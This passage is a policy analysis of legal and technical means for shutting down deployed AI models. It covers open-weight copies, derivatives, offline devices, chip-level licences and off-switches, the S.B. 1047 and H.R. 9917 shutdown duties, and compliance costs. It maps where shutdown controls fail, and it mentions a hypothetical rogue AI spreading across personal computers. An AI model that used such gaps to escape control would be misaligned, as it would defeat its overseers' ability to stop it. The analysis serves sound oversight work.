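*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models on Hugging Face. It put their cumulative downloads at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier, although another passage gives over 3 billion. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months for its Qwen models alone, according to Fortune (2026). The analyst firm theCUBE Research put measured Qwen downloads at about two billion, possibly over a different period.

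These figures count downloads, which can overstate or understate the number of copies. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model file, so an automated test that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year and at most one lasting copy. But as Lambert and Brand point out, a company can download a model once and run it on its own servers indefinitely, and people also obtain models from other sites.

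Downloads better indicate which kind of model is spreading. About 75 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), many of which can run on a good laptop. Open-weight models are also common in research. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers from 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44.0 per cent used an open-weight one.

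The best evidence on where these systems run comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, which The Hacker News (2026) covered in January. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security firm, and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for computers that ran Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, and that answered requests from the public internet. In 293 days they found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. The largest cloud companies accounted for 32 per cent, and telecom and home networks for another 32 per cent. The researchers could not assign 16 per cent to any type of network. The remaining hosts, about a fifth of the total, were split among smaller hosting companies, universities and others.

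By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan missed every copy left in that configuration. Those copies may well outnumber the exposed ones on home and office computers.

### Withdrawing the download, revoking the licence, blocking the host

Withdrawing a download is quick and prevents new copies from that page. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its 200 most popular models make up 49.6 per cent of all downloads on the platform, so removing a few hundred pages would interrupt about half of the new downloads there, but it would not affect existing copies. Other accounts also republish popular models. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions, is the third-largest source of derivative models, according to an August 2026 Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

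Whether the developer can revoke a model's licence depends on the licence's terms. Many Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable rights to anyone who follows its conditions. Other licences let the developer terminate them after a breach, which gives the developer a legal claim against any user it can identify. A large company would probably comply with a termination notice, but an anonymous operator would never receive one. SentinelLABS could not attribute nearly a fifth of the hosts it found.

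The hosting company can do more, since it can shut down the rented server. Ansari rates this kind of access control as deployable today. By SentinelLABS's figures, the largest cloud companies could reach about a third of the exposed hosts, and all commercial hosting companies together perhaps half. But a hosting company has to know which customers run the model. According to Ansari, measurements of power and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy among cooperative customers, but verifying the details of a customer's work still requires inspecting its code or data. A blocked customer can also move to another provider or buy its own machine.

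Blocking at the host probably works best for the largest open-weight models. These need servers with several accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, so more of their copies are likely to run in data centres. A small model that fits on a laptop may have no hosting company.

### Fine-tuned derivatives

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, and publish or use the result under another name. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, reports 151,448 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face and more than 300,000 in all. If both counts are right, deleting every Qwen derivative from Hugging Face would leave about half of the known ones available elsewhere, along with any copies already downloaded. Constellation Research reports that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared on the site each day in the first seven months of 2026.

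Withdrawing the original model has a limited effect on its derivatives. Some are adapters, small files that change the behaviour of the original and cannot run without it, so a new user would need to find the original elsewhere. Others contain a complete set of weights and run without the original. Derivatives are also difficult to find. Lambert and Brand identified them by a label naming the parent model on their Hugging Face pages, but Ansari notes that people can remove or forge information about a model's origin.

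The firm that runs a derivative model can still shut it down, even though the original developer has no access to it. For example, a bank that has fine-tuned a downloaded model for its own agents can add a gateway, just as it could for a hosted model. A law that required deployers to provide the shutdown function could therefore cover much commercial use, but it would not reach private or anonymous use.

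### Phones and offline devices

A phone's maker can replace or disable a model included in the operating system with an update. Users may also install apps that contain or download a model. The app store can withdraw such an app to prevent new installations, but copies that already work offline will usually keep working.

An update reaches only devices that the maker still supports, that connect to the internet and that install it. If each condition ruled out 10 per cent of the devices that met the previous ones (an invented figure), the update would reach about 73 per cent of all devices. SentinelLABS's method cannot test such an estimate, because phones do not normally answer unsolicited requests from the internet.

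An update could also add an expiry date, so that the model stops unless the device has contacted its maker in, say, the past thirty days. A device that later goes offline would stop without any command, although it must have been online once to receive the update. This is a reasonable retrofit for a translation app, where an unnecessary stop does little harm, but on a diagnostic device in a clinic with a poor connection, an expiry could harm patients.

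Developers often cannot update a model once someone has downloaded it to a personal computer. Users commonly compress such models to make them fit. SentinelLABS found that 72 per cent of the formats it saw, compressed and uncompressed, stored each parameter in four bits, roughly a quarter of the space of the usual sixteen. The model then runs in a program written by someone else. An update to that program would affect the model only indirectly, and the user could decline it.

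### Products whose maker has closed or ended support

A product that depends on its maker's servers stops working when the maker switches them off. Humane, which sold a wearable AI assistant, ended its service in February 2025 after agreeing to sell most of its assets to HP, and the devices lost nearly all their functions. A product that runs its model locally, however, keeps running after the people who could have corrected it are gone.

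When a company closes, a product that could be shut down centrally can also become one that cannot. Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, ran out of money in late 2024 and offered owners software to run the robot from their own computers. This was good for the children who used it, but it also removed the only central means of stopping every robot.

After a company closes, sending an update to its products usually requires its old update servers and the cryptographic key it used to sign its software. A buyer of the company's assets may obtain both. A regulator could also require makers to deposit them with a third party, but only while the company still exists. Without the key, the remaining option is to find the owners and persuade them to disconnect or replace the product. This could reach most units of a hospital scanner, because sales and maintenance records list the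 buyers, but probably few units of a cheap consumer device.

H.R. 9917 would not help once a company has closed, since its duty falls only on companies that currently operate the technology.

### The open-weight dispute over S.B. 1047

In 2024, early versions of California State Senator Scott Wiener's S.B. 1047 defined a full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives of a model. Supporters of open weights objected that a developer could not publish a model and still guarantee to stop every copy, so the duty would in effect prohibit open release of the largest models. That August, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that somebody might later shut it down.

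Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives the developer controlled. The final text also treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model as the developer of a new one, so a large company could not avoid a developer's duties by starting from someone else's weights.

This change was a sensible answer to the objection that compliance was impossible, since a law cannot usefully require a developer to do what no developer can. But it also meant that the shutdown duty no longer applied to a dangerous copy outside the developer's control. Protection against such copies had to come from the bill's other duties, including testing and safeguards, which a developer had to meet before releasing the weights.

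### How far H.R. 9917 reaches open-weight developers

Whether H.R. 9917 covers an open-weight developer depends mainly on whether the developer also sells access to its model. The U.S. House bill covers a company that operates the technology and offers it through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", if the company passes the size tests. A laboratory that only posts weights for download probably does neither. Both named examples normally leave the model on the company's servers, although one could argue that a download page is a "similar mechanism".

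A developer that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model, as Alibaba does through its cloud business, fits both parts of the definition. So does a cloud company that sells access to another firm's open-weight model, if it earns enough from it. The cloud company could comply easily, because it would only have to stop its own servers.

H.R. 9917 is less clear about a developer that both offers a model for download and runs it as a service. The developer would have to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity". S.B. 1047 limited its shutdown duty to what the developer controlled, but H.R. 9917 has no such limit. Read literally, it would cover downloaded copies that other people run, which the developer cannot stop. The Secretary or a court would more likely apply the duty only to the developer's own service, since the literal reading would make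 compliance impossible. Adding "within its control" to the bill would settle the question.

The Secretary must also consider "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", but the bill does not specify how this should affect the decision. The Secretary could include open-weight developers because copies of their models are the hardest to stop, or exclude them because they could not comply. A separate exemption protects those who offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which would help a university but not a developer whose licence permits commercial use.

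Even a rule that covered every American open-weight developer would miss most of the supply. Lambert and Brand, who classify models by where the developer has its headquarters, report 723 million downloads of American models, about 35 per cent of the total, and 1.15 billion of Chinese models, about 56 per cent. Congress could still regulate hosted access that Chinese firms sell in the United States, but it would have much less influence over the weights they publish.

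### Licences for chips already installed

Every copy of a model needs hardware to run, so a regulator able to disable that hardware could stop a copy that its developer can no longer reach. The usual proposal is for chips that stop working unless they regularly receive permission to continue. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that a command to stop would be unreliable because a chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from signals or disconnected from the internet.

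Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier designed such a licence for chips already in use. An update to the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip, would add the licensing mechanism. A regulator would then issue a small signed file that names one chip and gives it an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps in which a chip works. The chip would check the signature, confirm that it had not used the licence before, and count down the allowance as it ran. At zero it would stop computing until it received another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

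He estimates that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, with deployment possible within a year in the best case. The chip must be able to verify its firmware, prevent its owner from reinstalling an older version, and record used licences in memory that the owner cannot easily change. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100, a widely used AI chip, has these features, but it does not show how much of the protected memory is free.

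The amount of free memory on the chip affects how quickly a regulator could stop it. In the most secure version of the design, each licence permanently uses up a little of this memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If it had 100, used one per licence and had to last five years, each licence would need to cover about 18 days, and a regulator that decided to stop the chip just after issuing a licence would have to wait that long. Petrie also describes a version in which the chip requests new permission each time it starts, which avoids the memory problem but makes the system more complex. In either version, owners might try to stockpile licences.

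The main obstacle is that the owner of an installed chip has to accept the update. Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment under US export rules. These measures could well persuade large cloud companies, which own many of the chips and want to buy more, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who has smuggled the chips or intends to misuse them. The update also cannot add protection that the hardware lacks, so an owner with the right equipment could attack the chip physically.

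### Off-switches that need new chips

Petrie's later design makes physical attack much harder, but a manufacturer has to build it into the chip. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control a circuit the chip needs to work. Each block would generate a random number and accept only a licence that the regulator had signed for that number, so nobody could reuse a licence. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

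Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit once designers add defences against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. He rates hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

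| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it could cover | Installed chips with suitable security features, if their owners accept the update | Only chips that manufacturers build with it |
| Estimated time | About a year in the best case | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Protection against physical attack | Limited to what the chip already has | High in the design, but no prototype to test |
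| When a stop takes effect | When the current licence runs out, possibly after weeks | When the current licence runs out, probably after days |

The time estimates in the right-hand column, which Ansari takes from earlier work on on-chip controls, total five and a half to eight years. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the off-switch. Their share of all computing power might shrink quickly, because the stock of computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months, according to an estimate cited by Petrie. If that rate continued for four years, today's chips would provide less than 4 per cent of the total. But those that hadn't worn out could still run a great many copies of existing models.

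Both designs are too slow for an emergency like the faulty purchasing agents in the earlier example. They are also indiscriminate, because a chip without a licence stops everything it is running. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for only switching chips on or off, and for focusing on people who should not have them. A model can also misbehave on a chip that its owner is entitled to use. The paper proposes controls that can slow a chip to varying degrees, but acknowledges that most hardware enforcement still exists only as policy proposals.

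The designs are meant for data-centre accelerators, so most small models would be unaffected in any case. A laptop can run many of the models that make up three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Barnett and colleagues rate monitoring or restricting consumer computers at low readiness.

### Chipmakers' objections and the replies

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes built-in kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would create a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit and damage trust in American technology. He distinguished kill switches from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, which the owner chooses to use.

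Petrie's design deals with some of the security problem. In its main version, the chip stores only a public key, which checks signatures but cannot create them, so taking the chip apart would not let a thief issue licences. Several independent bodies could have to approve each licence, and different batches of chips could use different keys. Destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie wants encrypted backups in several places. These are good precautions, but they do not eliminate the risk that Reber describes, and they require organisations to protect the keys for as long as the chips are in use.

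A faulty security block could also prevent legitimate work. Petrie accepts this but replies that manufacturers already manage the same risk with the many other components they build into a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is more cautious and calls for further research, partly to ensure that the added components do not reduce a chip's training performance.

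Better engineering cannot do much about the loss of trust. A government that controls the licences could switch off computers in another country, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this. Joint control by several governments might be more acceptable, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) has the more modest aim of using firmware to make smuggled chips less useful, and does not claim perfect security. That seems more achievable, but it would not stop a dangerous system running on a legally bought chip.

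Chipmakers might also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Petrie suggests that licensing could let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. But those customers probably would not want chips that a foreign regulator can disable.

### Building the capacity before systems spread

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that governments must develop the means to halt AI before they need them. According to their appendix on emergencies, shutting down a rogue system is relatively straightforward while it remains in data centres that authorities can find. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically possible. They list ideas for further research, including cutting off parts of the electricity grid, using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area, and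 deploying cyber weapons, any of which could easily do more damage than the AI system.

They therefore want governments to start tracking AI chips soon. Most of the plans they examined for halting dangerous AI depend on restricting open release, and they see no technical obstacle to such restrictions. They describe their readiness ratings as preliminary best estimates. The plans also all aim at least partly to halt AI development, which most of the lawmakers discussed here have not proposed.

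The argument about timing is persuasive even to someone who doesn't share that aim, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Old copies also stay in use. Google released Gemma 2 in July 2024 and its successor in March 2025, yet Gemma 2 was still the third most common model family on the hosts that SentinelLABS found.

Delaying the release of a model's weights also has a drawback. SentinelLABS concludes that the features that make open weights hard to govern also support research and allow uses that hosted services cannot match. A developer could reduce this drawback by first offering a new model as a hosted service, then publishing the weights some months later, once testing and ordinary use have had time to reveal its faults. The developer could still shut the model down during those months.

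## Cost estimates: what it takes to build and keep a shutdown function

Even a developer that keeps a model on its own servers has to pay for a way to shut it down, and so do the firms that build on that model. Governments have seldom estimated this cost separately. They have mostly estimated the cost of whole AI laws, in which a shutdown function is one of many requirements, and have left out several things that a working shutdown function needs.

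### The components and who pays for them

| Component | Who pays first | When | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, credentials and connections | Deployer of an agent; provider of a hosted model | Once, with yearly upkeep | Number of systems |
| Engineering of the control point and stop command | Whoever runs the server or gateway | Mostly once | Partly the firm, partly the number of systems |
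| Fallback capacity | Deployer | Yearly | Business processes that rely on AI |
| Staff on call | Provider and deployer, separately | Yearly | The firm |
| Drills | Deployer, with the provider's help | Yearly | Number of systems |
| Documentation and audit | Provider | Once, then yearly | Partly the firm, partly the number of systems |
| Slower operation | Deployer and its customers | Continuously | Actions that have to wait for a check |
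| Renewed approval | Maker of a regulated product | After each change that triggers it | Number of products |

Over *t* years, a firm with *n* systems pays

*C = F₀ + nS₀ + t(F₁ + nS₁)*

where *F₀* and *F₁* are the one-off and yearly costs that the firm has however many systems it runs, and *S₀* and *S₁* are the one-off and yearly costs of each system. A gateway belongs mostly in *F₀*, because the firm builds it once, while connecting each agent to it belongs in *S₀*. The losses that an actual shutdown causes are extra.

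Yearly costs can easily exceed one-off costs. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which at €32 an hour comes to about €280,000. Paying someone to be on call at home is much cheaper, but that person needs the authority and knowledge to stop the system. Fallback capacity is harder to price because its cost depends on how much service the deployer wants to preserve. A deployer that runs a downloaded open-weight model must itself pay for nearly everything in the table, since no provider shares the work.

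Software checks add little delay. The gate that Khan tested added about a millisecond to each write, so a million writes a day would add about 17 minutes of waiting in total, spread over all the running copies. Human approval is far more expensive because it takes staff time. In a hypothetical case where staff spent one minute on each of 1,000 actions a day, they would need almost 17 working hours daily.

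### The 2021 study for the European Commission

The best-documented European estimate predates the AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of meeting five proposed requirements for an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop. Using a cost model from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, they listed the activities each requirement would make necessary, assigned each activity a number of minutes, and multiplied the time by a wage. They then added the cost of purchases and new staff, and checked the results with industry representatives.

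Human oversight cost €7,764 per system. Of this, €864 paid for 27 hours of recruitment, software upgrades and training at €32 an hour, and €500 paid for software. The remaining €6,400, more than four-fifths of the oversight cost, paid for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time for a year. All five requirements together cost €29,277, about 17 per cent of the development cost.

Renda and colleagues listed a "stop" button as one of six activities that human oversight might require. Others included monitoring for anomalies and telling users that an algorithm had made a decision. They didn't price these activities individually, so the €7,764 figure doesn't show what the button alone would cost. They also described the requirement as a poor fit for the standard tables. They did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept,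 or whether compliance would require redesigning the system. The last unknown matters most for a legacy system, because adding a command to a program that already has a control point may take a few days, but an old agent that runs under an employee's login may need a partial rebuild.

The staffing assumption is also low for an emergency function. A tenth of a full-time post is about 195 hours a year, or less than four hours a week. That may be enough to review logs and keep the software up to date, but it would not cover having anyone available at night. The calculation also leaves out fallback capacity and drills. Most participants at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the pay of both the general staff and the data scientist would raise the estimate to about €15,000.

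Some firms already do this work, however. Renda and colleagues assumed that every system would need action, then deducted a share for existing practice, which they expected to reach 36 per cent of all compliance costs by 2025. A provider of a hosted model that can already refuse requests would presumably save more than that on the stop function, while the maker of an old stand-alone product might save nothing.

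Some drawbacks of oversight do not appear as spending. In the public consultation that Renda and colleagues reviewed, respondents objected that human involvement can be especially harmful where AI is used for its speed, as in high-frequency trading or avoiding an accident. This is a stronger objection to approving each action than to a stop button, which causes no delay until someone presses it.

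### The Commission's own figures

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which relied mainly on the 2021 study, gives lower estimates. It estimates a one-time cost of €6,000 to €7,000 and a yearly cost of €5,000 to €8,000 for each application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The yearly cost is close to the study's €7,764 for human oversight and probably covers much the same work. If so, a large part of it would fall on deployers, whose staff do the overseeing.

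These amounts add up to a first-year cost of €14,000 to €22,500, compared with the study's €29,277 before any certification. One reason for the gap is that the Commission left out some categories of cost, as Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* They recommended treating the two documents as separate sources. Both predate the final AI Act and the wide use of agents, and €170,000 is a poor guide to a frontier model whose training cost more than $100 million.

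### When a stop function triggers a new approval

For some regulated products, the paperwork may cost more than the engineering. EU law generally requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to certify riskier products. Renda and colleagues estimated that certifying a single AI system would cost €23,000, or €16,800 if the product already had to pass another assessment.

Only part of this estimate concerns oversight. The study allowed 30 hours for the firm to document its human oversight, costing €960, and six hours for the notified body to review and test it. At the body's assumed rate of €400 an hour, those six hours would cost €2,400, although a table in the study gives €1,600. If a manufacturer added a stop function and the notified body re-examined nothing else, the fee and paperwork would cost about €3,400. A full reassessment would cost roughly five to seven times as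 much.

Which of these applies depends on whether the new function counts as a substantial change to the product. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) lists updating the documentation and the assessment after such changes among the Act's duties. In November 2025 the rules were still unclear enough that the European Commission promised guidelines on substantial modification in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). A manufacturer that fears a full reassessment has a reason to delay adding the stop function lawmakers want.

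Waiting for approval also costs money. Renda and colleagues described delayed entry to the market as a major cost but did not put a price on it, and they found that qualified notified bodies were in extremely short supply. For an existing product, the delay costs the maker little if it can keep selling the old version in the meantime, but the product then goes without the new function for longer.

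### From one system to the whole economy

Estimates for the whole economy vary far more than estimates for one system, mainly because analysts disagree about how many systems a law will cover. For 2025, Renda and colleagues projected compliance costs in the EU of €347 million to €726 million if a tenth of all AI systems were high-risk. Covering every system would multiply both figures by ten. Adding certification would have raised the €726 million figure to about €1.5 billion.

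The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to arrive at much higher totals. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, traced headlines about a $36 billion cost to the Center's paper. The Center also claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this claim was false and that the Center had confused the Commission's assessment with the supporting study.

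The €400,000 figure can be traced to Renda and colleagues, who gave €401,450 as the highest first-year cost for a firm of 100 employees with no quality management system (a documented set of procedures for controlling how it develops its products). The Center applied its figure to businesses with up to 50 employees, but the study's range for a firm of 50 was €216,000 to €319,000. That is still a heavy cost for one product, but most of it pays for the procedures and their audits, and very little for a means of stopping the system.

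The Commission's more recent estimates concern savings. When it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, in November 2025, it expected simpler technical documentation for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole package, which also covers data and cybersecurity rules. Simpler documentation reduces the cost of describing a stop function but not the cost of building or staffing one. The proposal also let firms wait up to 16 months for technical standards before applying the high-risk rules. This could spare some firms from building a stop function twice, first to their own reading of the law and then to the standard.

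### Hours, wages and numbers of firms

American estimates use the same basic method. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examined California's official estimate for a rule that makes businesses assess the privacy risks of their data processing. The state's economists assumed that each business would need 120 hours of work in the first year. They valued each hour at $56.40, the average hourly pay of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which brings the cost to $6,768 per business. The total depends on how many businesses the rule covers.

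| | Share of businesses covered | Businesses | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 25% | 13,082 | $89 million |
| Medium case | 50% | 26,163 | $177 million |
| High case | 100% | 52,326 | $354 million |

The high case is four times the low one only because it includes four times as many businesses. All three cases use the same hours and wage, so the range doesn't reflect any uncertainty about how much work each business would have to do.

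Rinehart objects that California then averaged the three cases to get $207 million, and would have preferred a best guess with proper upper and lower bounds. He also questions the wage, because many small firms would hire consultants. At $148 an hour, a market rate he found for cybersecurity consultants, the cost per business rises to $17,760. Both criticisms seem right, but his own ten-year totals are less reliable. He uses the official figures to estimate that this rule would cost $4 billion to $7 billion, but $207 million in the first year and no more than $62 million in each of the next nine add up to at most $765 million, before he discounts the later years.

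He also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the hours. Two estimated 400 to 580 in the first year, and the third estimated 90 to 250. Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic", and chatbots' guesses are weak evidence that the official number is too low. The US Government Accountability Office provides better evidence that official estimates go wrong. Rinehart reports that in 2018 it reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

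### A worked example: 3 systems or 300

To see the effect of a fixed cost, suppose two firms must each set up a quality management system at the same cost. On the low estimate of Renda and colleagues, the system costs €180,000 once, after subtracting items that belong to a single product, and €71,400 a year for an annual audit and a full-time member of staff. It would serve all of a firm's duties under the AI Act, so these figures are an example of a fixed cost, not an estimate for a shutdown function.

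Both firms also pay the study's figure of €7,764 per AI system for human oversight, which the example treats as a one-time cost of €1,364 plus €6,400 a year. In the formula above, *F₀* is 180,000, *F₁* is 71,400, *S₀* is 1,364 and *S₁* is 6,400.

| | Firm with 3 systems | Firm with 300 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost in the first year | €251,400 | €251,400 |
| Fixed cost per system | €83,800 | €838 |
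| Total cost per system, first year | €91,564 | €8,602 |
| Total cost per system, each later year | €30,200 | €6,638 |
| Total cost per system over five years | €212,364 | €35,154 |

In the first year, the smaller firm pays more than ten times as much per system as the larger one. Over five years, the gap narrows to about six times because the firms pay the set-up cost only once.

The example probably overstates the larger firm's costs per system. It includes 30 full-time data scientists, but five might be enough with a shared gateway. The firm's yearly cost per system in later years would then fall from €6,638 to about €1,300. But a firm with 300 systems is also likely to have more employees and more complicated procedures to set up and audit, which would raise its costs. Renda and colleagues assumed that half of the set-up cost grew with the number of staff.

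A shutdown mandate could produce a similar gap even without a quality management system. An emergency rota, a gateway and a lawyer's reading of the rule each cost roughly the same for three systems as for thirty. Some participants in a workshop held for the 2021 study proposed that small firms share compliance platforms, and they could share a gateway or emergency desk in the same way. But each firm would depend on the platform operator to stop its systems when asked and to avoid stopping them by mistake.

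### What the American bills would cost

It is unclear whether any official body has estimated developers' costs under H.R. 9917 or S.B. 1047. The text of H.R. 9917 contains no estimate. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost after a full committee approves it, and no full committee had approved H.R. 9917 by late November 2026. State fiscal analyses tend to focus on the government's own spending. One analysis of A.B. 1064, a vetoed California bill on companion chatbots, estimated that a proposed state board would cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year, according to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026).

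A federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 gives some indication of how many companies a shutdown requirement might cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted quarterly reports from companies that trained very large models or owned very large computing clusters. According to Rinehart, the bureau expected zero to 15 companies to qualify and estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Three industry groups replied that the estimate was far too low. H.R. 9917 uses different tests but would probably also cover only a few companies at first, so its total cost depends much more on how much work each company has to do than on how many are covered.

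Nobody has published a reliable figure for that work. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose it takes a company 20,000 hours, or about ten engineers working for a year. At the $91.14 an hour that California used for software developers, the work would cost $1.8 million. At $395, the highest market rate Rinehart cites, it would cost $7.9 million. The total for 15 companies would be $27 million to $119 million, again a more than fourfold difference, but this time because of the wage. A company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend 0.4 to 1.6 per cent of one year's covered revenue.

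Companies would have to keep checking their systems for compliance, because the U.S. House bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to reissue the shutdown rule every year. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. After an emergency order, they would have to notify users where practicable and undergo a government audit, which could include an on-site inspection.

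### Penalties under H.R. 9917

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it violates the Act. At the maximum, a company with $500 million in annual covered revenue would owe a full year of that revenue after 250 days. The maximum for violating the emergency-order provisions is $20 million a day, so the same company would owe that amount after 25 days.

These are maximums. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing if the company wanted one, and consider how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, and whether it had disclosed the problem and tried in good faith to comply. A minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. This clause would help a company whose stop command fails in a drill because of a software fault. It probably would not help one that never built a way to suspend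 individual accounts, although the bill doesn't define "technical defect."

Because the maximum daily fine is the same for every company, it takes a smaller share of revenue from larger ones. A year of fines at $2 million a day comes to $730 million, which is 146 per cent of covered revenue for a company at the threshold but less than 1.5 per cent for one with $50 billion. Building the function would still usually cost less than paying the fines. At the invented estimate of $7.9 million, the engineering costs less than four days of maximum fines.

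The higher penalty matters most when a company thinks an order is wrong. The company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force while the Secretary takes up to five days to answer. A company that kept its system running for those five days could face up to $100 million in fines, so most would comply before contesting the order. Their customers would then bear the losses from a mistaken order, and the bill does not provide compensation for them.

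### The dispute over burden and competition

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the critics' case in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He expects companies to do only what the government requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety" and discourage them from competing on safety. He also argues that American developers would be at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. He compares this to commercial drones, where the United States demanded years of approvals while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

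The drone comparison fits H.R. 9917 poorly because drone operators had to wait for permission before flying, while the bill does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The comparison fits the EU's certification system better, since certification can delay a product. Thierer does not estimate what a shutdown function would cost. If the cost is near one per cent of a year's revenue, it is unlikely to decide a contest with Chinese developers. Customers abroad might still prefer a system that the US government could not order its maker to switch off, and engineering estimates do not include those lost sales.

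His point about the baseline is more persuasive. A company could meet the bill's main requirements with a switch that cuts off every customer at once and a tool that suspends accounts, without helping any customer prepare to lose the service. But this supports a better-designed minimum as much as it supports having none. He also assumes that without a minimum, companies would compete on how well they can stop their systems, which customers can hardly judge before an emergency.

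Supporters of mandates can answer concerns about burden by pointing to the thresholds. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that such thresholds are meant to limit a rule to firms whose activities are riskiest and which can best afford to comply. Under H.R. 9917, a start-up with three agents built on another company's model would not have to build a shutdown function. The Secretary would also have to consider whether compliance costs might "unduly burden a small business concern" when updating the definitions each year.

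Thresholds determine who must comply but do not limit the cost of complying, as O'Keefe and Frazier note. They also do not stop a large provider from passing its costs on. If a provider with $500 million in revenue spent $7.9 million on its shutdown function, it could recover the money in a year by raising prices 1.6 per cent. A small deployer that pays $2,000 a month would then pay $32 more. It would probably spend much more on its own fallback. H.R. 9917 does not require ordinary deployers to have one, but it would be a wise expense for a firm whose supplier may have to stop without notice. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* makes a related criticism of the 2021 European study, that a total for compliance costs leaves out what firms pass on to consumers and any disproportionate effect on small businesses.

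The EU AI Act protects small firms less, because it selects systems by use. Some of Renda and colleagues' interviewees said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. The EU's data protection law may have had a similar effect. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the law led about a third of the apps on Google's store to leave. Such withdrawals lower the measured cost of compliance, because firms that have left the market no longer have compliance costs.

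### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to do much of the compliance work. They usually disagree about whether to regulate AI, but they agree that future agents should be able to file reports, follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into company procedures, train employees and answer regulators' questions. They quote the law professor Paul Ohm as expecting compliance costs to fall close to zero, but they are less optimistic. They think automation will help little with physical tasks, work that requires a human, or rules that impose a fixed waiting period.

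Much of a shutdown function falls under those exceptions. An AI agent could keep the inventory current, search old code for paths around the gateway, and draft the documentation. The savings would be substantial, especially when retrofitting a poorly documented system. But a drill has to involve the people who would act in an emergency, and a manual fallback requires people who still know how to do the work. A firm could automate the decision to stop, though it would probably still want someone on call for false alarms. If the agent that maintains the stop mechanism is built on the same model as the system to be stopped, a single fault could also affect both the system and the mechanism.

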